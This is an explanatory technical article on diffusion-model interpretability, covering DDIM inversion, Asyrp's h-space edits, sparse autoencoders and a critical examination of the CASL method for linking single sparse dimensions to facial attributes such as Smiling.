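# Testing whether a sparse latent dimension in a diffusion model corresponds to a named facial attribute

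## Diffusion models, sparse dimensions and face attributes

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces pictures by removing noise in many small steps. As it generates a portrait, its inner layers hold thousands of numbers, which researchers can change before letting the process continue. Suppose that raising one of these numbers makes the face in the finished picture smile. The number may represent smiling, but it could instead represent an open mouth, raised cheeks, or an unnamed mixture of features that happens to include a smile. It may also play no part in how the model ordinarily draws smiles, and only give the experimenter a way to force one.

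*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether single sparse dimensions in face-generating diffusion models correspond to named attributes. It converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then matches single entries to attributes such as Smiling or Young and changes an entry to see how the face changes. The paper calls this edit a causal probe and explicitly does not propose it as an editing method. Most of the methods it uses date from 2020 to 2023, and what the probe can show depends on how they work.

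### Denoising, and running it backwards

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. The training procedure takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ counts noise levels from 0 (clean) up to $T$, often 1,000, and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed schedule that falls from 1 to nearly 0, so that $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the value of $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that actually went in. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean picture, since one can solve the formula above for $x_0$:

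$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

A sampling procedure makes a new picture by starting from random noise and using the network at every step from $t$ to $t-1$ until $t$ reaches 0.

The early sampler, DDPM (for denoising diffusion probabilistic model), adds a little fresh noise at each step. That makes it impossible to determine which starting noise a finished picture came from, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one can leave the fresh noise out and keep the same trained network. Their deterministic sampler, DDIM, uses the update

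$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The first term is the predicted clean image, scaled for the next noise level. The second, usually written $D_t$, adds back the right amount of estimated noise and so points towards the current noisy image. Without randomness, the same $x_T$ always produces the same image.

It also means that the procedure can run in the other direction. Starting from a real photograph, one applies the same rule with $t$ increasing:

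$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

This process, called DDIM inversion, produces a noise image $x_T$ from which the ordinary sampler can approximately regenerate the photograph. It makes experiments on real faces possible, because researchers can invert a photograph and then alter something while regenerating it from that noise.

Inversion is only approximate because an exact version would need the network's noise estimate for the noisier image, which does not exist yet at that point. As *DIA* (2025) describes, the procedure substitutes the estimate from the neighbouring step. Song and colleagues measured the resulting error on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps in each direction, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. The square roots give a typical error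 of about 12% of the brightness range with 10 steps and 1% with 1,000. For faces, He and colleagues report "small but non-negligible deviations" even when they change nothing. They therefore score the unedited regeneration separately as a reconstruction baseline, and any change that an edit seems to cause has to be compared with it.

### The bottleneck and Asyrp

The noise-estimating network is usually a U-Net. Its first half gradually shrinks the image's height and width while storing more numbers at each position, and its second half restores the original size. Skip connections carry the output of early layers to the matching late ones. The narrowest layer, in the middle, is the bottleneck. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) describes an architecture for 256-by-256 images in which the bottleneck is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 numbers at each position.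 The bottleneck therefore holds 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as the image itself.

Kwon and colleagues named the activations at this layer h-space and proposed editing images there. They chose this layer partly because of experiments in which they trained the same kind of edit on other layers. Edits to the first six layers hardly changed the picture, edits to the layers next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and edits to later layers produced severe artifacts.

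Their method is Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process, and the asymmetry answers a specific problem. Suppose an editor shifts the network's noise estimate by $\Delta\epsilon$ and uses the shifted estimate in both terms of the DDIM update. The predicted image moves one way, the added noise moves the other way, and the next image changes by only

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

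where $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise variance that belongs to step $t$, so that $\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1}(1-\beta_t)$. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 0.001$, the image moves by about 0.0007 of the shift. If the shift enters the predicted-image term alone, the figure is about 0.71, a thousand times more. Asyrp therefore uses

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

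with these symbols:

- $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are the noisy image now and after the step.
- $\alpha_{t-1}$ is the share of the clean image's variance that remains at the next noise level.
- $\Delta h_t$ is the vector that the editor adds to the bottleneck activation at step $t$.
- $\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)$ is the noise estimate with that addition in place, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the estimate without it.
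- $P_t(\cdot)$ turns a noise estimate into a predicted clean image, as above.
- $D_t(\cdot)$ multiplies a noise estimate by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$.

The U-Net must run twice per step, once with the addition and once without. The edit applies only during the noisier steps, when the picture's broad content takes shape. For a smiling face from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, Kwon and colleagues apply it from $t = 1000$ down to 513, then denoise normally, and from 167 onwards add some random noise to sharpen the result.

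The cancellation argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns a single step. Effects in the same direction can add up over many steps, and a sampler that takes fewer, longer steps has a larger effective $\beta_t$ in each. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied the shift to both terms and still obtained semantic edits. They found that the asymmetry amplifies edits but is not required for them. The asymmetric update is therefore best understood as a way to make a shift's effect visible. An edit that appears only under strong amplification would be weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention.

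Something still has to determine the vector $\Delta h_t$. Kwon and colleagues train a small network to produce it from the current activation, with one such network per attribute and 1,000 images for training. The training signal comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, both of which output vectors in a common space, and the closer the two vectors lie, the better the fit. For smiling, the authors take the phrases "face" and "smiling face" and compute the difference $\Delta T$ between their text vectors. They also compute the difference $\Delta I$ between the image vectors of the edited and the unedited picture. The loss is

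$$L = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I\rVert\,\lVert \Delta T\rVert}$$

and it falls to zero when the picture has changed in exactly the direction in which the phrase has changed. A further term penalises large differences between the two pictures.

The result is whatever change in the bottleneck moves the image the way CLIP's text vectors move. If the step from "face" to "smiling face" also includes a little youth or make-up, the main term of the loss rewards those too, and only the penalty discourages them. For example, when He and colleagues scaled an Asyrp smile direction from −2 to 2, changes in identity, hairstyle and gender grew along with the smile.

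Even so, Kwon and colleagues found that an h-space shift optimised to make one face smile also makes other faces smile. Doubling the shift strengthens the effect, reversing it reverses the effect, and shifts for different attributes can be added together. Averaging the shift over 20 images, or using one constant vector for all time steps, made little difference for ordinary facial attributes. Their evidence for these properties is mostly example images. As a control, they applied a random vector of the same size as the smile shift, and the face stayed realistic and changed only slightly. This shows that not every shift of that size produces a smile, but also that a realistic-looking result is little evidence that a shift was meaningful.

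The bottleneck holds only some of the information about an image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two samples but kept each sample's starting noise, high-level properties such as gender swapped too, while the backgrounds stayed the same. The skip connections carry the rest of the information around the bottleneck. A number in h-space can therefore represent at most the part of an attribute that passes through the bottleneck.

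The two routes also interact. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a vector usually changes the overall size of the bottleneck activation. That size normally varies with the size of the skip-connection features, and disrupting this relation can produce visible artifacts. Some of an edit's effect on a face may therefore come from pushing the network into an unusual state rather than from the attribute. Kwon and colleagues (2022) left open whether h-space keeps its properties in models that denoise a compressed version of the image. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) has since used h-space in such models to guide artistic style, and found that clusters for individual artists stay well separated at several noise levels.

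### Sparse autoencoders

A direction such as Asyrp's smile shift involves all 512 channels of the bottleneck. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so the simpler approach of finding one neuron per attribute may not work. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a well-known vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can occur in the same layer, perhaps because the most frequent or important properties get their own neurons.

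In a toy case of overlapping storage, a layer has two neurons to represent three properties. A smile adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation, eyeglasses add $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and a beard adds $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first neuron rises with a smile and falls with either of the others, so its value alone doesn't always identify which properties are present. But if a face has just one or two of them, the two neurons' values together do. For example, only a smile with eyeglasses gives $(0.5, 0.87)$. The scheme fails when a face has all three, because the sum is $(0, 0)$, the same as for a face with none. Overlapping storage therefore works only if properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposes that if a network relies on sparsity to pack its properties in, a search for directions that rebuild each activation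 from only a few parts may recover them.

A sparse autoencoder carries out that search. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, trained on stored activations while the large model stays frozen. In the form that He and colleagues use, leaving aside an extra input for the time step, the two halves are

$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

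The activation $h$ has $C$ numbers and the code $z$ has $K$, with $K$ much larger than $C$. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. The function $\phi$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is one sparse dimension. The decoder multiplies it by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction in activation space, and adds up the results to obtain the rebuilt activation $\hat h$. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

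$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared error keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original. The other term, the sum of the entries' absolute values, penalizes every active entry. In the toy case, a code could also represent eyeglasses as "some smile, some beard and even more eyeglasses", since equal amounts of all three cancel. That code has a larger sum than "eyeglasses" alone, so the penalty rules it out. A higher penalty weight $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and, usually, a worse reconstruction.

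The first evidence that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features came from language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a one-layer model. Anthropic, where they did the work, reports that the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used automated measures and found its sparse directions easier to interpret than those from alternative methods.

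None of this guarantees that a dimension will match a word people use. Neither part of the loss refers to smiling or any other attribute. If two properties nearly always appear together, a single entry for the pair can give a lower loss than two separate ones, and many facial properties could be paired this way. In *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2024), making a face older without also adding eyeglasses required a special technique.

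He and colleagues add that sparse dimensions are harder to label for images than for text. Researchers often label a dimension by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A word is discrete, but a smile involves the mouth, cheeks, eyes and the geometry of the whole face, so the strongest examples can be interpreted in several ways. CASL addresses this by adding supervision after the autoencoder is trained, through a learned concept map for each attribute.

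### Faces and their labels

Three photo datasets recur in this research. CelebA, from 2015, contains about 200,000 pictures of some 10,000 celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. These include Smiling, Young, Big Nose, Blond Hair, Eyeglasses and No Beard, which marks the absence of a feature. CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 of these pictures in high resolution. FFHQ has 70,000 high-resolution portraits from Flickr, with more variety in age and background, but it does not include CelebA's 40 labels.

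The face-generating models in these experiments are trained on pictures alone, without attribute labels. If such a model has a separate internal representation of Smiling, it formed without anyone marking which faces smile. Researchers use the labels afterwards to sort pictures into those with and without an attribute, or to train a classifier to score it.

The labels are a rough standard. They reduce smiles of varying degrees to a yes or no, and labels such as Young and Big Nose record an annotator's opinion. The labels also contain errors and correlate with one another. CLIP defines attributes differently, because the Smiling label describes one celebrity photograph, while CLIP's "smiling face" reflects how captions across the web use those words. A sparse dimension could match one of these definitions closely and the other only loosely.

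## How CASL ties a sparse dimension to an attribute and edits it

CASL uses CLIP's definition of an attribute to find its sparse dimensions. Its training losses do not involve the CelebA labels, which He and colleagues use afterwards to test the result.

The method starts from a hypothesis about why a shift such as Asyrp's has side effects. He and colleagues suppose that the shift for an attribute $c$ is a sum of a few more basic directions:

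$$\Delta h^{(c)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i^{(c)}\, b_i, \qquad \lVert \beta^{(c)} \rVert_0 \ll K$$

The $b_i$ are directions in h-space that all attributes share, the $\beta_i^{(c)}$ are the amounts of each direction, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero amounts. On this view, a smile shift also alters the hairstyle because the sum includes some unrelated directions. Their effects are too weak to see in a small edit but become visible in a large one. Someone who knew the shared directions could keep the relevant ones and leave out the rest.

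CASL looks for the sparse dimensions that correspond to an attribute in three stages. It first trains one sparse autoencoder per face model, then learns one concept map per attribute. Last, it picks the dimensions with the largest weights in that map and edits only those.

### Stage 1: encoding the bottleneck

CASL applies the same autoencoder separately to each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck's 8-by-8 grid. Each position is an input of 512 numbers, and an expansion factor of 128 gives it a code with 512 × 128 = 65,536 entries. One face at one time step therefore has about 4.2 million code entries, nearly all of them zero.

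A sparse dimension therefore has 64 values per face, one for each position. In a 256-by-256 image, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and a smile covers several patches. Since the earlier U-Net layers have already mixed information from the surrounding area into each position, a dimension can still respond to smiling, but it has to do so separately for each patch.

The encoder is standard, except that it first adds a learned time-step vector $e(t)$ to $h$. Bottleneck activations drift a little as the noise level changes, and He and colleagues found that this addition slightly improved reconstruction. The encoder ends with ReLU, so no entry of $z$ is negative. The loss is the usual squared error plus a sparsity penalty, which they implement as the average absolute activation rather than the sum. Because the average is over 65,536 entries, their default penalty weight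 of 32 comes to about 0.0005 per unit of activation.

Training runs for 100 passes through the data, with 64 images (4,096 positions) per step, and takes about six hours on one A100 graphics processor. The encoder and decoder have separate weights because tying them noticeably worsened reconstruction at large expansion factors. Each sparse dimension therefore has an encoder row that determines when it is active and a separate decoder column that determines what it adds to the reconstructed activation.

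### Stage 2: from two phrases to a concept map

He and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and learn a third vector for every dimension. For one attribute, the concept map $W_\Delta$ has 512 rows and 65,536 columns. Together with an offset $b_\Delta$ of 512 numbers, it turns the code at each position into a shift of the activation there:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta = b_\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i\, w_i$$

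Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_\Delta$. This linear map replaces the small network that Kwon and colleagues trained for Asyrp, whose two layers process each position of the bottleneck directly. The linear map is easier to analyze because its output is a sum with one term per sparse dimension, so one can examine one dimension's contribution and drop the rest.

Nothing so far refers to smiling. The human concept enters, as in Asyrp, through a pair of phrases. Smiling keeps Asyrp's "face" and "smiling face", Young has "person" and "young person", and Big Nose has "person" and "person with big nose". Training adds $\Delta h$ to the bottleneck, lets the U-Net finish its noise estimate, and converts that estimate into a predicted clean image $\hat x_0$. It then adjusts $W_\Delta$ and $b_\Delta$ to reduce

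$$L = \lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\,L_{\text{dir}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\lVert \hat x_0 - x_0 \rVert_1$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture and $L_{\text{dir}}$ is Asyrp's CLIP loss, which compares the change in the picture, $\Delta I$, with the change in the phrase, $\Delta T$. For faces, the weights have the ratio 3 to 1.

CASL takes its CLIP term from *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021), which used it to retrain a whole diffusion model for each edit. Kim and colleagues decided against the simpler alternative of matching the edited picture directly to the target phrase, because this tends to make the results too alike, and changes can easily raise the CLIP score without producing the intended content. The CLIP term compares two differences instead, which avoids much of this because every picture has its own starting point.

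The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute differences between pixels. It penalises every change, including the smile itself, in proportion to the area and brightness involved. New hair colour therefore adds a large penalty, while a slightly older look around the eyes adds very little. For human faces, Kim and colleagues added a separate term that penalises a change of identity, which CASL lacks.

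As He and colleagues write it, the loss compares $\hat x_0$ with the input photograph. In Asyrp, Kwon and colleagues instead compare it with the model's own unedited prediction at the same time step. The choice matters because a prediction made from a very noisy image is blurred. Compared with a sharp photograph, it would differ in sharpness as well as in the smile, and both differences would enter $\Delta I$. He and colleagues say they follow Kwon and colleagues here, so the notation may be imprecise.

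The map is trained only through a loss backpropagated through CLIP and the U-Net, because no one knows the correct $\Delta h$ for any face. The main text also calls this stage a "lightweight linear regression" that finishes within minutes, but a regression needs a known correct output for each input, and this map has about 33.5 million weights per attribute. He and colleagues learn those weights from 1,000 images. At a single time step, the images supply 64,000 codes, fewer than the 65,536 weights to be determined for each of the 512 channels, so many different maps could produce exactly the same edits on the training images. Using 50 time steps supplies more codes, but codes from neighbouring steps are likely to be similar. Retraining from a different starting point would help show whether the same dimension still ranks first, but He and colleagues do not report such a test.

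### Which dimensions gain weight

A short calculation shows how the training distributes weight over the columns. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift at position $n$, in other words the direction in which a small change to that shift would raise the loss fastest. Because the map is linear, the gradients for a column and for the offset are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_n z_{n,i}\, g_n, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_\Delta} = \sum_n g_n$$

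where $z_{n,i}$ is the activation of dimension $i$ at position $n$.

Training updates a column only at places where its dimension is active. If a dimension is inactive on all 1,000 images, its column keeps its starting values. If those values are random, they would still count in the later ranking, which could be a problem. Baker (2026) therefore started the map at zero when rebuilding CASL for comparison in *ESSI*, which proposes a more efficient way to find the sparse dimensions for a named concept.

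The same formula limits which dimensions can produce a smile. On an unsmiling face, the map can use only the dimensions that are active in that face. A dimension that is active only in smiling faces would detect smiles very well, but it would be inactive on the faces where the edit matters most. Its column can still gain weight from training faces that already smile, where it might learn to widen the smile. But dimensions that are active in many kinds of faces have more chances to gain weight, whatever they ordinarily represent.

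Every position in every image contributes to training the offset $b_\Delta$, so the offset may produce a large part of the edit. The success of Asyrp's constant shift makes this plausible, although that shift could vary across the grid and $b_\Delta$ cannot. If the offset does produce much of the edit, the columns mostly encode corrections to it. He and colleagues do not report how much of the trained edit comes from the offset and how much from the columns.

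The stated loss also has no term that would make $W_\Delta$ sparse, so training does not push it towards the handful of non-zero amounts in the original hypothesis. Because the code is sparse, only a few columns act at any one position, but these columns differ between positions and between faces. The sparsity in the hypothesis comes from the selection in the third stage, which discards most of $W_\Delta$ even though its columns were trained together.

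Discarding columns can introduce side effects. Suppose that the activation has two channels and that the right shift for a smile is $(1, 0)$. Two dimensions are always active together with value 1, and their columns, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, -0.5)$, sum to the right shift. The selection keeps only the first because it is larger, so the edit becomes $(1, 0.5)$. If the second channel affects apparent age, the single-dimension edit also changes age, although the full map did not. Discarding columns can also remove side effects, if the discarded columns caused them.

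### Stage 3: ranking the dimensions

He and colleagues choose the dimensions for attribute $c$ with

$$\mathcal I_c = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\lvert W_\Delta^{(c)}\rvert\big)$$

and explain the bars as the absolute value of each entry. The formula is incomplete. An entry of $W_\Delta$ belongs to a pair, one dimension and one of the 512 channels, so the largest entries are not yet a list of dimensions. Some rule has to reduce each column to a single number first.

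Baker ranked the dimensions by the length of the column, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That is a natural reading, but other rules can rank a different dimension first. With four channels, the column $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ has length 1.0 and the column $(0.9, 0, 0, 0)$ has length 0.9, so the first ranks higher by length but the second ranks higher by largest entry. If an experiment edits only the top dimension, the choice of rule may determine which dimension is tested.

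Both rules also omit how active a dimension is. A dimension with a column of length 0.4 and a usual activation of 0.1 ranks above one with a column of length 0.2 and a usual activation of 2, though the second contributes ten times as much to the trained edit. A column's length also depends partly on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. If the autoencoder had made one dimension's activations half as large and its decoder column twice as long, the reconstruction would be the same. The concept map could double the matching column to produce the same edit, and the dimension would move up the ranking for no meaningful reason. Multiplying each column's length by the dimension's average activation before ranking would remove this problem.

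Because CASL trains a separate map for each attribute, the same sparse dimension could rank first for two attributes, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

### The single-dimension edit

For the edit itself, called CASL-Steer, He and colleagues define a vector with one entry per sparse dimension. The entry is the chosen strength $\alpha$ for selected dimensions and 0 for all the others. They multiply this vector entry by entry with the current code and pass the product through the concept map:

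$$\Delta h_c = W_\Delta\,(\boldsymbol\alpha \odot z)$$

CASL calls $z$ the "semantic basis" and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ the coordinate in it. This wording is confusing because a basis would consist of vectors in activation space, but $z$ holds plain numbers. Those vectors are the columns of $W_\Delta$.

With a single selected dimension $j$, every other term of the product is zero and the formula reduces to

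$$\Delta h_c = \alpha\, z_j\, w_j$$

The shift is the strength $\alpha$ times the dimension's activation $z_j$ times its column $w_j$ of the concept map. For example, in a two-channel activation with $z_j = 1.5$, $w_j = (0.3, -0.1)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the shift is $2 \times 1.5 \times (0.3, -0.1) = (0.9, -0.3)$. If $z_j = 0$, the shift is $(0, 0)$ at any strength.

The edit uses the same direction in activation space at all 64 positions, and the concept map sets that direction. How far each position moves depends on how active the dimension is there, and positions where it is inactive do not change. The edit can therefore amplify an existing response but cannot start one. A negative strength reverses the direction.

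The formula no longer includes the offset $b_\Delta$. This is reasonable because the offset doesn't belong to any particular dimension, but the edit then lacks whatever part of the smile the offset was trained to produce.

CASL's edit uses the dimension's activation, $z_j$, but moves along $w_j$ rather than the decoder column. Researchers editing with a sparse autoencoder more often raise or lower $z_j$ and decode the change, which moves the diffusion model's activation along the decoder column. Baker's method inserts an object by adding the decoder columns of the selected dimensions, in amounts that do not depend on whether those dimensions are active in the picture. In CASL, the decoder column is trained to rebuild activations and $w_j$ is trained with a CLIP loss. Neither loss requires the two to point the same way, which affects what the edit can prove about the dimension.

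CASL adds the shift to the original activation, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction do not affect the image. It then follows Asyrp's procedure, including the asymmetric update.

### Settings with more than one value

On several points the main text and the appendix of the paper disagree.

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor | 128 (65,536 dimensions) | 32 (16,384 dimensions) |
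| Activations for training the autoencoder | 50 time steps between 999 and 500 | One fixed time step |
| Timing of the edit | One injection | Every step from 999 to 500, about 50 in all |
| Dimensions in the edit formula | Only the selected ones | All of them |

Some of these inconsistencies look like leftovers from different versions of the experiments. The main text gives 512 × 128 = 65,536 when it describes one of its tests, so at least that test used the larger autoencoder. Training on one fixed time step seems to conflict with the appendix's remark that the autoencoder receives time information to capture variation between steps 500 and 999. With a single time step, $e(t)$ would be constant and could not capture that variation. The appendix formula with all the dimensions is probably shorthand, since the main text clearly states that the comparison on CelebA-HQ uses only the top one.

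The inconsistency about timing is more serious. According to the main text, the edit "injects a single latent shift", but according to the appendix, it applies at every denoising step down to $t = 500$ and its influence accumulates. When Kwon and colleagues changed the number of steps, they rescaled each shift to keep the total over all steps the same. By that rule, a single injection of strength 128 corresponds to about 2.6 at each of 50 steps. If CASL applies 128 at all 50, the total is 50 times as large.

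Repeating the shift also makes each edit depend on the earlier ones, because at each step the encoder computes a new code from a picture they have already altered. The next shift is larger if the altered picture makes dimension $j$ more active, and smaller if it makes it less active. The final face therefore reflects about 50 interventions and the responses to them, whereas the change from a single injection can be traced to one shift in one activation.

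The appendix also states that the repeated edit leaves the early generative dynamics unaltered, although steps 999 to 500 are the early half of generation. The cut-off at step 500 is the same for all attributes. Kwon and colleagues instead chose theirs based on how closely the predicted image already resembled the original, and edited for longer when the two phrases were further apart in CLIP's text space.

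As Baker notes, the paper also omits the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps for the concept map, and does not identify the 1,000 images. These details matter for such a large map. Baker tried 34 combinations of layer, optimiser, learning rate, training length and number of denoising steps on a different image generator, with everyday objects in place of facial attributes. The CLIP loss did not fall at all in ten of them, and the largest reductions came from a learning rate of 0.01 and thousands of training steps. Those values may not carry over to faces, but the results suggest that the map's quality, and therefore the ranking, depends on choices that a reader would have to guess. According to He and colleagues, the supplementary material contains the code, which should answer most of these questions for anyone who has it.

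### Strengths chosen by eye

In CASL, He and colleagues set the strength $\alpha$ separately for each attribute, adjusting it until the change was visible in edited validation images and the face still looked realistic. On CelebA-HQ, they chose 64 for Big Nose, 96 for Beards and Eyeglasses, 128 for Smiling, Young and Blond Hair, and 160 for Narrow Eyes and Arched Eyebrows. For churches, they used 16 for every attribute. They did not use their numerical score to choose $\alpha$ because it requires attribute labels, which many datasets lack, and cannot measure any property without a label.

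The CASL paper attributes the differences in strength to how common each attribute is, saying that abundant ones such as Smiling typically need less. Its values do not fit this well, since Smiling needs twice as much strength as Big Nose and more than Eyeglasses. A simpler explanation is that $\alpha$ multiplies both the column and the activation. A short column or a weakly active dimension needs a larger $\alpha$ to change the face by the same amount, so the strengths of two attributes are not directly comparable.

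During training, the whole concept map acts at a strength of 1. To produce a visible change with the top dimension alone, He and colleagues multiply its contribution by 64 to 160. Either that dimension supplied only a small part of the trained edit, or the trained edit was itself faint. In the first case, the concept map does not concentrate an attribute in one dimension, and the single-dimension edit greatly amplifies a minor part of the trained one. The second case is possible because the CLIP term depends only on the direction of the change, while the L1 penalty favours small changes.

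Choosing the strengths on validation images is good practice because it keeps the test images out of the decision. But the experimenters raised each strength until the attribute appeared, so a visible smile at $\alpha = 128$ is partly a result of that search. A better test is how much else in the face changes at that strength, because the experimenters' choice by eye controlled for realism but not for each of the other attributes.

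## What an edit to one dimension can and cannot prove

He and colleagues edit a single dimension to check whether a direction "truly corresponds to a human-defined concept". Correspondence could mean several things, and a smile that appears after an edit is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

### Four claims

For the sparse dimension that CASL ranks first for Smiling, one could claim any of the following:

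- Information: the dimension's activation differs between smiling and unsmiling faces. Testing this takes labelled faces and no edit.
- Sufficiency: a push tied to the dimension is enough to make an unsmiling face smile. The test is an edit.
- Reliance: the diffusion model uses the dimension when it draws smiles without interference. The test is to take the dimension's contribution out of smiling faces and see whether the smile weakens.
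- Specificity: the dimension stands for smiling and for no other attribute. The test is to measure the other attributes after the edit, and to check whether they also activate the dimension.

A dimension could respond to every smile while the later layers ignore it, which would satisfy only the first claim. Editing the dimension could also force a smile through a route that the model never normally uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, makes this point about steering in general, noting that adding a feature's direction may bypass the computation that would ordinarily have created the feature.

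In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the kind of evidence they need. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, this shows that intervening there can change refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found the mechanism behind ordinary refusals. CASL's edit is the same kind of evidence, so on its own it mainly helps show whether changing the dimension is sufficient to change the attribute.

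Even sufficiency has a weak and a strong form. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use "sufficiency" only for edits that set a feature to values it takes on natural inputs, and call the effect of a push of any size "control". They tested a sparse dimension in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that earlier researchers had linked to questions about unfamiliar entities, such as films and cities. A strong push along its decoder column raised the share of these questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they set the dimension near the top of its ordinary range, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

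They also copied the dimension's value between matched questions, one about something familiar and one about something unfamiliar. Carried over to faces, their measure would be

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}$$

where $c_0$ is an unsmiling face, $c_1$ a matched smiling one, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ the dimension's natural values in each. $Y(c, Z)$ is the smile score of the picture that results when face $c$ gets value $Z$. A result of 1 means that the copied value reproduces the whole natural difference, and 0 means that it reproduces none. The Gemma dimension scored 0.12, and copying in the opposite direction removed 0.07 of the difference. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The test is passable, since a set of 147 sparse dimensions for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, in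 another model, scored about 0.95 both ways.

This distinction matters because CASL uses strengths of 64 to 160. If the learned column $w_j$ were identical to the decoder column, a strength of 128 would raise the dimension to 129 times its natural value. The two columns may have very different lengths, so the actual increase could be much smaller or larger. He and colleagues do not report how large their shifts are compared with the ordinary variation between faces.

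The closest precedent for testing specificity is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models. *RAVEL* has Llama 2 7B complete a sentence about which continent Paris is in, but replaces one feature's value with the value it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. The "Cause" score is the share of cases in which the answer changes as it should, here to Asia. The "Iso" score, for isolation, is the share in which answers about other attributes stay the same, such as French as the language spoken in Paris. The overall score averages the two.

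Features built from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% on unseen entities, compared with 40.5% for replacing the entire activation. The best method, trained for both goals at once, reached 60.1%. No supervised method could separate a city's country from its language. Faces may have similar pairs, since some attributes are linked in real faces. A side effect on a linked attribute would then come from the diffusion model rather than from a flaw in the edit.

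RAVEL's paired scores carry over well to images. Reporting them separately prevents an edit that barely does anything from looking precise, and one edited portrait shows all the attributes at once, whereas RAVEL needs a new prompt for each. However, RAVEL can check its results against known answers, such as which continent Paris is in. Nobody can say exactly how much older a face should look when a smile deepens its lines.

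### The circularity objection

The main objection to CASL's probe has four premises:

1. He and colleagues trained the concept map to make faces smile, as CLIP measures it.
2. The single-dimension edit moves the activation along $w_j$, which is a column of that map.
3. They chose dimension $j$ because its weights in that map are large.
4. They raised the strength until the smile was visible.

A smile is therefore likely to appear even if dimension $j$ normally represents something else. All four premises follow from the paper's description of its method, so the dispute is about how much they weaken the evidence.

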